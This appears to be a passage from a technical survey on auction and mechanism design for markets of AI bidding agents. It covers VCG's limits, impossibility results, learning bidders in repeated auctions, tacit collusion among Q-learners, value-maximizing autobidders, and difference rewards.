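Suppose the platform distrusts A and multiplies its bids by 0.8 before comparing them. A's bid of 0.90 then counts as 0.72, so B wins with 0.80 and pays 0.72, the lowest bid that would still have won. A higher bid never lowers an agent's chance of winning, so both models should bid honestly. The rule is truthful but inefficient, since it gives the prompt to the model with the lower value.

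### Budgets

VCG is efficient only under several conditions. *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions* (2019) states two that concern the agents: their values must be private, and their utility must be linear in money. If agent B's information would change agent A's estimate of its own value, A's best report depends on what B knows, and truthful reporting is no longer dominant.

Linearity in money means that an agent's profit is its value minus its payment, however large the payment. A budget breaks this condition. If A has only 0.50 to spend, it can't pay the 0.80 that a second-price auction would charge, and B gets the prompt even though A values it more.

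Changing the payment rule can't fix this in general. *Efficient Constrained Combinatorial Auctions* shows that if even one agent has a budget, no deterministic mechanism can be efficient and dominant-strategy truthful while never leaving an honest agent worse off than staying out. Lavi and May prove a similar impossibility for two agents and two identical items, even if everyone knows the budgets. Their result assumes that the mechanism never pays agents to take part.

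Some analysts respond by comparing welfare with a lower benchmark, the highest total value possible when each agent's value is capped at its budget. In this example, that benchmark is 0.80. Roughgarden and colleagues report that, under minor extra assumptions, the smoothness guarantees from the previous section hold against this benchmark.

### Exact optimisation

The argument for Groves payments requires the platform to find the best allocation for the reported values. With many items this can take too long, so a platform might use an approximate algorithm and calculate VCG payments from its output. Nisan and Ronen show that truthful reporting is then generally no longer a dominant strategy.

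In their example, Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. A faulty algorithm always gives the item to the second-highest bidder, and the VCG formula charges that bidder the third-highest bid. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice can win by bidding less than Bob, but Bob can respond by bidding less than Alice, and nobody has a dominant strategy. Each agent's profit is still welfare plus a constant, so when Alice gains by lying, she also corrects the algorithm's mistake. But several agents may try to correct it at once, and then even Carol can end up with the item.

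Nisan and Ronen call an allocation algorithm reasonable if an item that only one agent wants always goes to that agent. They prove that in auctions of several items, VCG payments with a reasonable algorithm are truthful only if the algorithm always finds the optimum, so a better approximation doesn't restore truthfulness. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm always finds the optimum. A designer can keep truthfulness by limiting the allowed allocations in advance and always choosing the best of them, but this excludes some good allocations.

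Sometimes no payments of any kind work. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, study a greedy algorithm that assigns items one at a time to whichever agent gains most from the next item. If agents have diminishing returns and report honestly, it achieves at least half the optimal welfare. They then give a case with two agents, Red and Green, and two items, a and b. Red's report is fixed, and Green may have either of two sets of values:

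| | a | b | Both | Greedy gives Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 6 | 11 | |
| Green, first case | 11 | 10 | 18 | both items |
| Green, second case | 9 | 10 | 19 | b only |

If Green has b, adding a is worth 8 to it in the first case and 9 in the second, but the algorithm gives Green the extra item only in the first case. No extra charge for a can stop Green from lying in both cases, because it would have to be at most 8 and also at least 9. The algorithm therefore violates weak monotonicity, a version of Myerson's condition for agents with several private numbers.

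As a partial remedy, Nisan and Ronen propose a "second chance" mechanism. Along with its values, each agent submits a procedure that suggests other inputs for the algorithm to try, and the platform keeps the outcome with the highest reported welfare. An agent that knows of a helpful lie can suggest it in the procedure and still report its values honestly. This makes honesty sensible for any agent that knows of no better strategy, which is a weaker guarantee than dominance.

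### Finishing time instead of welfare

VCG maximizes a sum of values or minimizes a sum of costs, but a platform that splits a job among several models may care more about when the last model finishes. Theorists study this as a scheduling problem with n machines. The time each machine would take on each task is its private information, and each machine acts to maximize its payment minus the time it spends working.

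*Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives a simple case where VCG does badly. There are n tasks, and each takes 1 hour on the first machine and slightly more on any other. VCG minimizes total work, so it gives every task to the first machine, which finishes after n hours. Giving each task to a different machine would take only slightly more than an hour. VCG therefore takes nearly n times as long as the best schedule, and it never takes more than n times as long.

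The 1999 Nisan-Ronen conjecture held that no deterministic truthful mechanism could guarantee a ratio better than n. For two decades the best proven lower bounds were small constants, first 2 and later 3. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, showing that the limit holds even with unlimited computing power.

Their proof uses tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. For any truthful mechanism with a bounded ratio, they find a case where one machine shares one such task with each of the other n − 1 machines, and each of the others could do its task in about z hours. Weak monotonicity lets them set the first machine's times so that it still receives every shared task and needs about (n − 1)z hours for them. They then add a z-hour task that only the first machine can do, which brings its total to about nz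 hours. If the other machines had done the shared tasks, everything would have finished in about z hours.

Randomisation roughly halves the loss. A mechanism is truthful in expectation if honesty maximises each agent's profit, averaged over the mechanism's random choices. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, November 2026) and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, November 2026) both proved that no such mechanism can guarantee a finishing time below (n + 1)/2 times the optimum on n machines. Li proved the same bound and found a mechanism that attains it for seven or more machines. With ten machines, the best guarantee is 5.5 times the optimal finishing time, compared with 10 times without randomisation.

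The number comes from a case with the same structure, except that every task takes an hour on any machine that can do it. A symmetric mechanism that considers each shared task separately favors neither machine, so the central machine gets half of the shared tasks on average. Together with its own task, it works for 1 + (n − 1)/2 hours, although the machines could have finished everything in one hour. The difficult part was showing that a truthful mechanism can't do better by coordinating its decisions across tasks.

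The limit depends on machines having a separate private time for every task. If the machines differ only in overall speed, each has one private number, and Christodoulou and colleagues note that a truthful mechanism can achieve the optimal finishing time.

### Who covers the difference

VCG payments rarely add up to zero. In an auction this causes no trouble, because the platform keeps the money. A group of agents that trade among themselves may have no outside party to take it. Green and Laffont cite several proofs that no mechanism can always be efficient, be dominant-strategy truthful and balance its payments within the group.

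Suppose B already holds the right to serve a prompt, and that right is worth 0.80 to B and 0.90 to A. Selling it to A would create 0.10 of welfare. For truthful reporting to be dominant, each agent's profit must change by the same amount as total welfare, so A and B must each gain the full 0.10. A therefore pays 0.80, B receives 0.90, and someone else must supply the 0.10 difference.

Returning a surplus to the agents can also distort their bids. If A wins a second-price auction and the platform passes its payment on to B, B gains by raising its bid to just under A's bid of 0.90. The group could instead ignore one agent's report and give that agent the money. The others would still do best by reporting truthfully, but welfare is lost whenever the ignored agent should have won.

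### Collusion and false identities

When truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, no agent can gain by lying alone, but agents can still gain by lying together. Green and Laffont give an example with three agents and a shared project that is worth −3 to the first and +1 to each of the others. The total is −1, so the project should not go ahead. If the second and third agents each report +3, the project is approved. Neither pays anything, because removing either one's report would leave a total of zero, which is still enough for approval. Together they gain 2, while the first agent loses 3.

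Green and Laffont prove that no efficient, dominant-strategy truthful mechanism can prevent such collusion for coalitions of any given size. The colluders in their example also take a risk, because each would have paid 2 for a project worth 1 if the first agent had reported −5. In a large population with normally distributed values, the expected gain per member becomes negligible for coalitions somewhat smaller than the square root of the population. If a platform knows which agents are cooperating, for instance because one company runs several of the models, it can treat the group as a single agent.

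An agent can also collude with itself by entering under several names. In an example from Lehmann and colleagues, a bidder values a pair of items at 6 and its only rival values the pair at 5. Under its own name, the bidder wins and pays 5. If it enters as two bidders who each offer 4 for one item, each pays 5 − 4 = 1, for a total of 2.

The trick doesn't reduce welfare here, because the bidder should have won anyway. But if each false bidder offered 5, both would pay nothing, and the bidder would profit even if the pair were worth only 0.01 to it. Welfare would then be 0.01, when it could have been 5.

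Lehmann and colleagues show that false names can't help an agent if its rivals, taken together, have diminishing returns. This condition always holds when every agent wants only one item, as in the example with the coding and translation tasks. It can fail when agents want several items, even if each rival has diminishing returns individually. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, no auction for m items that is designed to resist false names can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the optimal welfare, which is less than 10% for 20 items.

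### Truthful auctions can have bad equilibria

Even when all these conditions hold, efficiency requires that agents play their dominant strategies. In the bad equilibrium of the second-price auction described earlier, suppose the prompt is worth 1 to A and nothing to B. A bids 0, B bids 1, and B wins and pays nothing, so welfare is zero. Both agents are using weakly dominated strategies, but neither would earn more by bidding truthfully, given the other's bid.

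The price of anarchy for this auction is therefore 0. It becomes 1 if the analyst counts only the truthful equilibrium.

A weaker assumption, that no agent bids above its value, already restores a guarantee. The proof follows the one for first-price auctions, with honest bidding as the deviation:

1. If the highest rival bid is p, an agent with value v earns at least v − p by bidding honestly, and never makes a loss.

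2. At equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to honesty. Applying step 1 to the agent with the highest value gives:

   expected total profit ≥ expected optimal welfare − expected winning bid

3. Nobody overbids, so the winning bid is at most the winner's value, which is the welfare of the outcome. Total profit is also at most welfare, because the winner's payment isn't negative.

4. Welfare is therefore at least the optimum minus welfare, which means that it is at least half the optimum.

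Step 3 fails in the bad equilibrium, where the winning bid is 1 and welfare is 0. In a first-price auction the winner pays its bid, so the bid counts as revenue and the proof needs no such assumption.

When one item is for sale and everyone knows each agent's value for it, ruling out overbidding makes every equilibrium without random bids efficient. If an agent without the highest value won, its bid would be no higher than its own value, so the agent with the highest value could profit by outbidding it.

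*Bayesian combinatorial auctions* (Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira, 2016) proves that when several second-price auctions run at the same time, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal welfare if agents have complement-free values and do not overbid. Not overbidding means that an agent's bids on any set of items add up to no more than the set is worth to it.

Some equilibria achieve only half the possible welfare. Suppose A values a coding task at 0.80 and a translation at 0.40, B's values are the reverse, and each can do only one task. A bids 0.40 on the translation and nothing on the coding task, while B bids 0.40 on the coding task and nothing on the translation. Each wins its worse task for free and earns 0.40. To win its better task, an agent would have to pay 0.40, which would also leave it with 0.40, so neither gains by switching. Welfare is 0.80 out of a possible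 1.60.

Simultaneous first-price auctions guarantee 63% of the optimal welfare under similar conditions, without an assumption about overbidding. A truthful auction for each item can therefore give a weaker guarantee than an untruthful one.

The guarantee also weakens for a broader class of values, called subadditive, where the only requirement is that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden (2011), in *Welfare Guarantees for Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*, show that equilibria without random bids still achieve half the optimum if everyone knows the values, but that Bayes-Nash equilibria can do worse. Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, prove that these achieve at least a quarter when values are independent, and give an example that achieves about 48.5%. (Both papers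 use the inverse ratio.)

It is less clear that agents will avoid overbidding when they bid in several auctions at once, because overbidding isn't always weakly dominated there, as Roughgarden and colleagues point out. Even with one item, an agent that overbids against low rival bids loses nothing, so a bidder that learns only from its own profits may never learn that overbidding is a mistake.

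## Bidders that learn from repeated auctions

Honest bidding is only weakly dominant in a second-price auction. This matters for an algorithm that learns by trial and error from its profits alone, because an honest bid and a dishonest one often earn the same profit.

*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) shows that when an agent raises its bid by one step on a grid of allowed bids, its profit changes only if the highest rival bid is exactly at that step. An underbidding agent can therefore learn to bid its true value only if rival bids keep landing between its current bid and that value. If agent A has settled on bidding 0.90 and agent B's value is 0.80, every bid that B might sensibly make loses and earns zero, so B's profits give it no reason to move towards bidding truthfully.

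### A worked example

The multiplicative-weights algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every available bid a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose a bid with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Work out what each bid would have earned against the rival's actual bid, and multiply its weight by e^(η × profit). The learning rate η sets how strongly the agent reacts.

Suppose A can bid 0.90 (its value) or 0.70, and B can bid 0.80 (its value) or 0.40. In a second-price auction they earn:

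| A bids | B bids | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |

A earns an extra 0.10 by bidding honestly when B is honest, and B earns an extra 0.10 by bidding honestly when A bids 0.70. In all other cases, bidding honestly makes no difference to the bidder's own payoff.

Let h be the probability that A bids honestly and s the probability that B bids 0.40. Both start at 1/2. If both agents have the same small learning rate, the average changes per round are:

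change in h = 0.10η × h(1 − h)(1 − s)

change in s = −0.10η × s(1 − s)(1 − h)

In percentage terms, h grows as fast as s shrinks, so h × s stays at its starting value of 1/4, and s approaches 1/4 as h approaches 1. B learns only from rounds in which A bids 0.70, and A stops bidding 0.70 before B has finished learning.

In the long run A always wins, so the outcome is efficient. But B still bids 0.40 a quarter of the time, so A pays 0.70 on average instead of 0.80.

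### Misreporting to one's own agent

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) proves a similar result for any number of bid levels. In its model, two users each enter a value into a bidding agent. The agents compete in a long series of auctions for identical items and never bid above the value they were given. If both use multiplicative weights in second-price auctions, the agent with the higher value eventually always wins, while the other keeps using every bid between zero and its value. In a simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, the average price was about 0.27, compared with 0.50 if both had bid truthfully.

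This gives users a reason to lie to their own agents. Suppose one user values the item at 0.4 and the other at 0.5. If both enter their true values, the first user always loses. If the first user enters 1 instead, its agent always wins in the long run and pays about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction. The auction is still truthful for anyone who bids directly, but a user's report to an agent also affects what the rival's agent learns.

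The lie also reduces welfare, since the item goes to a user who values it at 0.4 instead of one who values it at 0.5. The loss can be larger, because when one user enters a very high value, the price falls to about half of what the other user entered. A user could therefore profit by beating an honest rival whose value is almost twice its own, and welfare would be little more than half the optimum.

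In first-price auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan find that users have no such incentive. If the winner bids well below the loser's value, the loser learns from past results that it can profit by outbidding the winner. If the winner bids much more than it needs to, it learns to bid less. The winning bid therefore moves towards the loser's value, so users face roughly the prices of a second-price auction with honest bids. Entering the true value is then the best choice, up to a loss that vanishes over time. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the convergence result to auctions with a minimum price, where the winning bid approaches the minimum price or the second-highest value, whichever is greater.

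The proof covers two "mean-based" learners, algorithms that rarely choose a bid that has done much worse than another in the past. It assumes that the long-run pattern of bids settles down, which Kolumbus and Nisan observed in simulations but did not prove.

*On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Heymann, 2026) finds that bidders that always choose the best reply to their rivals' past bids can cycle far from equilibrium if the auction splits ties evenly. This can happen with just two bidders, two possible values and three positive bids. In earlier experiments, similar learners came close to equilibrium in many first-price auctions when tied bidders got nothing. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) reports that learners that adjust their bids by following the gradient of their profit consistently end up near the Bayes-Nash equilibrium,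 although the standard no-regret guarantees don't explain why.

### Learning rates and randomised auctions

In the worked example, B would get closer to honesty if it learned faster than A. If B's learning rate is r times A's, its long-run probability of bidding 0.40 is (1/2)^(1 + r). This is 25% when the rates are equal, 1.6% when B learns five times as fast as A, and 44% when A learns five times as fast as B.

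In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) prove a general result for two multiplicative-weights bidders with fixed values in essentially any deterministic, truthful auction of one item. The runner-up learns to bid its true value if the ratio of its learning rate to the winner's grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. If the winner learns at least as fast, the runner-up keeps underbidding on average. Setting the learning rates in advance doesn't help much, because nobody knows yet which bidder will be the runner-up.

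A platform can instead add randomness, so that honesty is strictly better than every other bid whatever the rival does. Aggarwal and colleagues give a simple auction with this property, which they call the staircase auction. The platform picks one of the two bidders at random and gives it the item with probability equal to its bid b. Each bidder's overall chance of winning is then b/2, and Myerson's formula sets its expected payment at b²/4. With a value of v, its expected profit is:

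vb/2 − b²/4 = v²/4 − (v − b)²/4

Any bid b other than v earns (v − b)²/4 less on average than bidding v. B now earns an average of 0.04 more per round by bidding 0.80 than 0.40, even if A always bids 0.90.

On its own, the staircase auction often gives the item to the weaker bidder or to nobody. But mixing a little of it into a second-price auction makes honest bidding strictly better than dishonest bidding. If the platform used it in 5% of rounds, chosen at random, A and B would both learn to bid honestly. Average revenue would rise from 0.70 in the pure second-price auction to about 0.78, while welfare would fall from 0.90 to 0.89. The mixture also removes nearly all of the gain from misreporting to one's own agent.

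The best share of random rounds depends on the number of auctions, T. Aggarwal and colleagues measure the platform's regret, which is the revenue it loses over all T rounds compared with a second-price auction with honest bids. If a share q of the rounds is random and bidders use the usual learning rate of about 1/√T, they need roughly √T/q rounds to learn to bid honestly. The random rounds cost revenue in proportion to qT. Choosing q = T^(−1/4) balances the loss while bidders learn against the loss from random rounds, making each of order T^(3/4). No single truthful auction rule used in every round can achieve regret of a lower order.

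A platform that can change the rule once can run the staircase auction for about √T rounds, until the bidders are honest, and then switch permanently to the second-price auction. This reduces the regret to order √T, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. For a million auctions, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000. The platform must fix the date of the switch in advance, because a bidder that could influence it might gain by misreporting.

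These results assume that the same bidder has the higher value in every round. Aggarwal and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no-regret learners in second-price auctions learn to bid their true values if each bidder draws a new value every round. B then sometimes faces a rival with a low value and finds out what a higher bid would have won. A market for varied prompts may resemble this case, since one model may be better at code and another at translation. A market for a single kind of task is closer to the fixed-value case.

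### Q-learning and tacit collusion

Experiments with another kind of learner seem to point the other way, with low prices in first-price auctions and high prices in second-price ones. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders that each valued an item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Both used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run payoff from each bid. It usually chooses the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. After each auction, it updates the estimate for the bid it used:

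new Q = 0.95 × old Q + 0.05 × (profit + 0.99 × highest Q)

The simulations ran each auction format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. Once the bidders had settled, revenue averaged 0.95 in second-price auctions, the highest possible, but only 0.24 in first-price auctions. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices favorable to themselves without communicating.

These bidders remembered nothing of past rounds beyond their estimates, so they couldn't plan to punish a rival for bidding high. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to how the learners adjust after one of them tries a different bid. Suppose both bid 0.20, and one discovers that 0.25 wins every time. The other starts losing and tries different bids until it also reaches 0.25. Each then wins half the time, as before, but pays more. Their estimates for 0.25 fall until 0.20 looks better again, and both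 return to it.

In a second-price auction, the winner has no reason to lower its bid to just above the rival's, because this wouldn't change what it pays. Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested whether having a dominant strategy explained the difference, by charging the winner a weighted average of the two bids. When most of the weight was on the losing bid, bids still rose to the competitive level, although these auctions have no dominant strategy.

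The problem largely went away in first-price auctions when bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won. They could then update the estimate for every bid after each round. Once one bidder moved to 0.25, the other could see that 0.20 would now always lose. Google began providing this information when it moved its display-advertising auctions to first-price in 2019.

The results are consistent with those of Kolumbus and Nisan. The Q-learning bidders had equal values, and the highest allowed bid was below those values. A losing bidder could therefore always gain by bidding higher, so neither ran out of feedback the way B did in the worked example. The multiplicative-weights bidders could calculate what every bid would have earned, and the same information restored competition among the Q-learners.

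Later work casts doubt on how common the collusion is. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the result, but it disappeared under other settings of the same algorithm and when Q-learners faced other popular learning algorithms. They suggest another reason first-price auctions might earn less from advertisers. Bidding agents in that market often maximize return on investment instead of profit, and the first-price auction then has lower revenue even at equilibrium.

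In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) varied ten features of the market and the algorithm together across 1,024 Q-learning simulations. In results updated in March 2026, average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, a difference small enough to be chance. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue far more, by about 21% of the average. With other algorithms, the format did affect revenue. Second-price auctions earned more from contextual bandits, which use information about each auction, and first-price auctions earned more from agents managing a budget.

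*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that Q-learners that experiment enough do not collude in pricing games, and finds little sign that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The 0.24 figure therefore shows what can happen with two similar learners and little feedback, but it is a poor predictor of results in auctions generally.

### Welfare and revenue

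The low bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment didn't reduce welfare, because both bidders valued the item equally. No-regret learning guarantees at least 63% of optimal welfare in first-price auctions, but it gives no comparable guarantee for revenue. For example, if A always bids 0.90 and B always bids zero in a second-price auction, neither has any regret and welfare is optimal, but revenue is zero.

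Revenue can also be low in first-price auctions. In an example from Kolumbus and Nisan, two bidders value an item at 1 and always bid the same amount, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, each in a quarter of the rounds. Each bidder earns about 0.271 per round, and neither could earn more than 0.27 by switching to a fixed bid. Average revenue is 0.46, less than half the item's value to either bidder.

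A stricter learning standard, called no swap regret, rules this out. A bidder meets it if replacing every instance of one of its bids with another bid would not have increased its payoff. The bidders in this example fail because either could have won every round in which it bid zero by bidding 0.01 instead. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) proves that with k bid increments, revenue comes within about 3/k + ε of the second-highest value after on the order of k⁵/ε² rounds. With 100 increments and ε = 0.1, that is around a trillion auctions, though revenue in the paper's experiments rose faster than the bound suggests.

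Bidders can also lose out. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) describes earlier proofs that a seller who knows the bidders' algorithm can take all of the welfare from many standard no-regret learners by changing the auction rules from round to round. Zhao shows that any no-regret algorithm can avoid this if it learns what share of the agent's values to assign to each bid, with higher values getting higher bids, rather than learning a separate bid for each possible value. The seller's average revenue then can't exceed that of the best truthful auction by more than a vanishing amount.

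Budgets make the no-regret assumption harder to justify. An agent with a budget usually bids its value times a factor that it adjusts as it spends, a method called pacing. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) proves that no computationally efficient pacing method can guarantee low regret to every bidder in repeated second-price auctions while keeping them all within budget. The proof assumes that certain problems, including finding a Nash equilibrium in general games, have no fast algorithm. The result holds even if the platform coordinates all the bids. In simulations with only three bidders, the factors kept cycling and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

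Welfare is more robust. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that if all bidders use a standard form of pacing, they achieve at least half of the best possible welfare, even if their bids never settle down. Welfare here counts each bidder's total value only up to its budget.

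## What a trained agent is optimising

The bidders in the previous section had to learn how to bid, but they all aimed to maximise profit. The proofs that honest bidding is a dominant strategy depend on that goal. Training or prompting can give an agent a different goal, and honest bidding may then no longer be its best strategy.

### Advertising bidders that maximize value

*Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) reports that automated agents place the bids for more than 80% of online advertising traffic. An advertiser typically sets a return-on-spend target, such as two dollars of sales for each dollar spent, and its agent collects as much value as it can without missing the target. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons for this arrangement: advertisers often fix their budgets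 in advance, they can easily check whether an agent met its target, and they find it hard to say what a click is worth in money.

If values are rescaled so that the target is 1, the agent's problem is:

maximize total value won, subject to total payments ≤ total value won

Suppose the platform sells two prompts in separate second-price auctions:

| Prompt | A's value | Highest rival bid |
|---|---|---|
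| Coding | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Translation | 0.60 | 0.80 |

If A bids honestly, it wins only the coding prompt and pays 0.50 for a value of 0.90. If it bids 1.5 times its value on each prompt, its bids are 1.35 and 0.90, and it wins both, paying 1.30 for a value of 1.50, which is within the limit. Its profit falls from 0.40 to 0.20, but profit isn't part of a value maximizer's objective. If the rival bids were honest, welfare falls from 1.70 to 1.50, because A wins the translation prompt, which the rival values more.

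In second-price auctions, a value maximizer does best by bidding m times its value for every prompt, with m as large as the limit allows. It then wins exactly the prompts whose price per unit of value is below m, so it buys the cheapest value first. It never needs m below 1, because if it bids its true value, it never pays more than the prompt is worth.

Deng and colleagues compare the price of anarchy for different groups of bidders:

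| Bidders | First-price auctions | Second-price auctions |
|---|---|---|
| All maximize profit | 0.865 | 1 |
| All maximize value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Some of each | 0.457 | 0.5 |

The second-price figures again exclude dominated strategies. The 0.865 figure is Jin and Lu's result for one item and independent values, while the autobidding figures cover many auctions at once. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) gives the second-price bound as 2, and *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* gives the mixed first-price bound as 2.188, both using the inverse ratio.

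The proof for value maximizers in first-price auctions is short:

1. Suppose an agent switched to bidding its true value everywhere. Its payments would equal the value it won, so it would stay within its limit. At equilibrium, it must already get at least as much value as this switch would bring.

2. Consider an auction in which this agent has the highest value, v. After the switch, it would lose only if a rival bid more than v, and the platform would then already be collecting more than v.

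3. Adding up over all auctions gives:

   total value won + total payments ≥ optimal welfare

4. No agent pays more in total than the value it wins, so total payments are at most welfare. Welfare is therefore at least half the optimum.

Two bidders are enough to reach this bound. Suppose A values only a coding prompt, at 1, and B values only a translation, at 0.99. A wins the coding prompt for free, then bids 1 on the translation and wins that too. B can't outbid A without paying more than the translation is worth to it. Welfare is 1 out of a possible 1.99. A profit maximizer in A's position would never pay for the translation, but A stays within its limit and has no reason to save the money.

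The mixed case is worse because a profit maximizer bids below its values, which makes it easier to outbid. Suppose A maximizes profit and values the coding prompt at 1. B maximizes value and wins a translation worth 0.547 for free, which leaves it 0.547 to spend on a coding prompt it can't use. B bids x or less with probability 0.16/(1 − x), for x between 0 and 0.84. Every bid in this range earns A the same average profit, 0.16, so A may as well bid zero. It then wins only 16% of the time, and welfare is 0.707 out of a possible 1.547, or 45.7%. If A maximized value, it could bid 1 and always win.

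An agent's goal can also lie between maximizing value and maximizing value minus payments. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* studies agents that maximize value minus t times their payments, where t is between 0 and 1. When some agents are value maximizers (t = 0), the guaranteed fraction of optimal liquid welfare stays at 1/2 as long as no agent's t exceeds about 0.797. It then falls to 0.457 as the largest t approaches 1. The same bounds hold for no-regret learners.

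A platform that can predict bidders' values can improve the guarantee by setting minimum prices. Deng and colleagues set one in each first-price auction, using a prediction that lies between a fraction γ of the highest value and the highest value itself. By their formula, the guarantee for mixed bidders rises from 0.457 without predictions to about 0.65 when γ is 0.5 and about 0.91 when γ is 0.9.

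Value maximizers may never reach an equilibrium. One simple rule raises the multiplier m while the agent is under its spending limit and lowers it when the agent is over. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a group of agents using this rule in second-price auctions can behave like Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behavior. Tiny differences in the starting multipliers then grow exponentially, which makes long-run bids practically impossible to predict. Welfare is more stable, since closely related rules still achieve at least half the optimum, as with pacing under a budget.

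### Difference rewards

A company that owns all the agents can choose their goals. If it wants to train them to maximize their total welfare, W, it could reward each agent with W. No agent could then gain at the others' expense, but W also depends on what all the others did, so it is a poor measure of any one agent's contribution. If 100 agents each add an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, W has a standard deviation of 1, and any one agent's effect is hard to see.

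David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed difference rewards as a solution:

reward of i = W(everyone's actions) − W(the same actions, but with i's replaced by a default)

The default is often to do nothing. Component i can't affect the second term, so any change in its action changes its reward and W by the same amount. In the example with 100 components, the subtraction also cancels the contributions of the other 99.

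This is a Groves payment with the second term as hᵢ, written directly into the reward. Nobody has to fund it, because the rewards are only numbers in a training run. The company does need to estimate what would have happened without each component, for instance by rerunning a simulation.

The best joint plan is always an equilibrium under difference rewards, since no single change can increase W, but there may also be worse equilibria. Suppose A can produce 0.80 by coding or 0.40 by translating, B's values are the reverse, and each picks one task. If both pick the same task, only the better result counts. When A translates and B codes, W is 0.80. If A switched to coding, its 0.80 would replace B's 0.40 and nobody would translate, so W would still be 0.80. Neither component gains by switching alone, although W would be 1.60 if both switched. VCG avoids the worse equilibrium because the platform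 chooses the whole allocation at once.

Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that equilibria can't be worse than half the optimum in a broad class of games that includes this one. His theorem requires that extra actions never reduce W and have diminishing returns. Each agent must also earn at least its marginal contribution, which is the amount W would fall without it, and the agents' total earnings can't exceed W. Difference rewards with a do-nothing default meet both of these conditions, since each reward equals a marginal contribution, and diminishing returns keep their sum at or below W. If W is zero when nobody acts, the proof goes as follows:

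1. Start at an equilibrium and imagine that the components could also carry out the optimal plan on top of their current actions. W would then be at least as high as under the optimal plan alone.

2. Because of diminishing returns, the increase in W is at most the sum of what each component would earn if it alone switched to its part of the optimal plan.

3. No component gains by switching, so this sum is at most the sum of current rewards, which is at most the current W.

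4. The optimal W is therefore at most twice the current W.

The guarantee fails when actions complement each other. If a program is worth 1 only when A writes it and B tests it, both can stay idle forever because neither would earn anything by acting alone. W is then zero.

### Agents that learn to share their rewards

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) lets agents change their own goals as they learn, so nobody has to calculate what would have happened without each agent. Each agent minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a reward, and it decides how much of its loss to keep and how much to assign to others. It trains on the part it keeps plus whatever others assign to it. If A's loss is 2 and B's is 1, and A assigns a quarter of its loss to B, both train on 1.5. The total is still 3, but B now has a reason to reduce A's loss.

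If every agent spreads its loss equally over the group, they all have the same goal. D3C starts with fully selfish agents and applies a penalty for sharing, so that they share only when it helps. To choose their shares, the agents would ideally minimize the price of anarchy, but in most games this is too hard to calculate. Gemp and colleagues instead consider only the short path from the agents' current strategies to their strategies after the next learning step, of size Δt. In terms of the cost ratio, where 1 is perfect, a version of the smoothness argument shows that for small steps:

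local price of anarchy ≤ the largest value over all agents of 1 + Δt × max(0, L′/L + g²/(mL))

L is the loss an agent trains on, L′ is the rate of change of L while all the agents learn, and g is the size of the gradient of L with respect to the agent's own strategy. The user sets the constant m, which is an upper bound on the smoothness parameter μ.

An agent's own learning step reduces its loss L at a rate of g². If m is 1, adding g² to L′ cancels this reduction and leaves only the effect of the other agents' steps. The bound therefore rises above 1 when the other agents' learning increases some agent's loss.

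The agents adjust their shares by following the gradient of a simpler version of this bound, which keeps only L′ and a small constant inside the maximum. In effect, an agent keeps its shares while its loss is falling and changes them when it stops falling. Gemp and colleagues compare this to "win-stay, lose-shift", a well-known strategy for repeated games. In reinforcement learning, where agents often can't calculate these gradients, each agent tries a random change to its shares for a while. If its loss rises, it moves its shares in the opposite direction.

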